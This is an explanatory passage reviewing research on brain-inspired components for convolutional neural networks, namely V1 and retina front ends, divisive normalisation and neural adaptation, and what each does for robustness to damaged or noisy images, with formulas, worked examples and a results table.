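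Researchers disagree about how much the resemblance to V1 matters. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues that these front ends must match V1's responses to make a network more robust. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) reported much weaker results with a different approach. It tested several V1-like components in networks fitted to brain data, and only one improved accuracy across all the damaged images, from 27.8% to 28.3%.

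The evidence on occlusion comes from simple images. *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images* (2026) reports that filters inspired by V1 helped a network recognise digits, letters and clothing behind stripes and grids. The baseline was LeNet5, a small early CNN, and the occluders were artificial, so the result doesn't show whether such filters would improve a modern network or help with natural occluders.

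### Adding the retina and divisive normalisation

Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a model of the two stages before V1, the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus. It measures how much each point differs from the average brightness around it, which can be written as

local contrast = (brightness − local average) / local average

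Halving the light on a scene halves both brightness values and leaves this contrast unchanged. The model then applies filters that compare a small centre with its surroundings. One of its four channels also divides the result by the local contrast, as some cells in the retina do.

| Relative gain on damaged images | ResNet-18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| V1 model | 10.3% | 2.8% |
| Retina model | 12.7% | 13.7% |
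| Both | 18.1% | 20.7% |

The combined front end helped with all four groups of damage and kept about 96% of the networks' clean accuracy. The gains are relative, so an 18% gain would raise a network's accuracy from 25% to 29.5%. The benefit for blur depended on the rest of the network. Of the four groups, the combined front end did worst on blur with ResNet-18 and best on blur with VGG16.

Dividing by local contrast is a form of divisive normalisation, which neuroscientists use to describe responses throughout the visual system. In a simple version, a neuron with input xᵢ gives the response

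rᵢ = xᵢ / (s + Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ)

The sum is the weighted activity of neighbouring neurons, and the constant *s* prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron's input is 10, the sum is 20 and *s* is 5. The response is 10/25, or 0.4. If the contrast of the image halves, the input and the sum also halve, and the response becomes 5/15, or 0.33, a fall of only 17%.

Divisive normalisation divides each response by activity from the current image, so it could correct some of the shifts in signal size that batch normalisation leaves in place. But it can't remove noise by itself. If noise doubles the divisor, the responses to the object and to the noise both halve, and the object is no easier to distinguish from the noise.

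Cirincione et al., in *Implementing Divisive Normalization in CNNs Improves Robustness to Common Image Corruptions*, added divisive normalisation to the V1 model. The new network kept 99% of the standard network's accuracy on clean images and had a relative gain of 18% on damaged ones. It was also closer than the model without normalisation to real V1 neurons in some properties, such as the response to contrast, but not in all.

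Other tests suggest that divisive normalisation also helps with undamaged images. *Divisive Feature Normalization Improves Image Recognition Performance in AlexNet* found gains in ordinary recognition. In *Neural Networks with Divisive normalization for image segmentation* (2022), normalisation helped networks divide street scenes into regions, with larger gains in bad weather. In the V1 study with the half-point gain, normalisation was the only component that helped, raising accuracy on defocus blur by about one percentage point.

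### Adaptation to a constant background

Divisive normalisation adjusts a neuron's response to what surrounds it in the image. Neural adaptation adjusts it to what came before, usually by weakening the response to something that stays the same. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* adds adaptation to a vision network by giving each unit a trace *s* of its past output *r*:

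s(t) = α · s(t − 1) + (1 − α) · r(t − 1)

The network subtracts a fraction of this trace from the unit's input. With α set to 0.96, as in that model, the trace takes about 17 steps to reach half the level of a constant output. The subtraction therefore weakens the response of a unit that has been active for a long time but hardly affects one that has just become active.

Adaptation could help a viewer see an object through noise that was there first, because responses to the noise would already have weakened when the object appeared. The clearest evidence for a similar effect comes from hearing. *Adaptation of the human auditory cortex to changing background noise* found that the brain suppresses a new background noise while a person hears speech, even if they are concentrating on a visual task. It attributes this mainly to bottom-up processes, including divisive normalisation, rather than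 to attention. Mischler, Keshishian and colleagues (2022) reproduced these changes in brain activity with a deep network in *Deep neural networks effectively model neural adaptation to changing background noise*.

*Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* reports that adaptation and lateral connections together helped a network recognise pictures shown in rapid succession, but those pictures had no added noise. In most of the experiments that compared people with CNNs, the noise and the object appeared together and only briefly, so adaptation had little chance to separate them. Adaptation may help more in everyday conditions, such as looking through a dirty window, where the dirt stays in place while objects move behind it.
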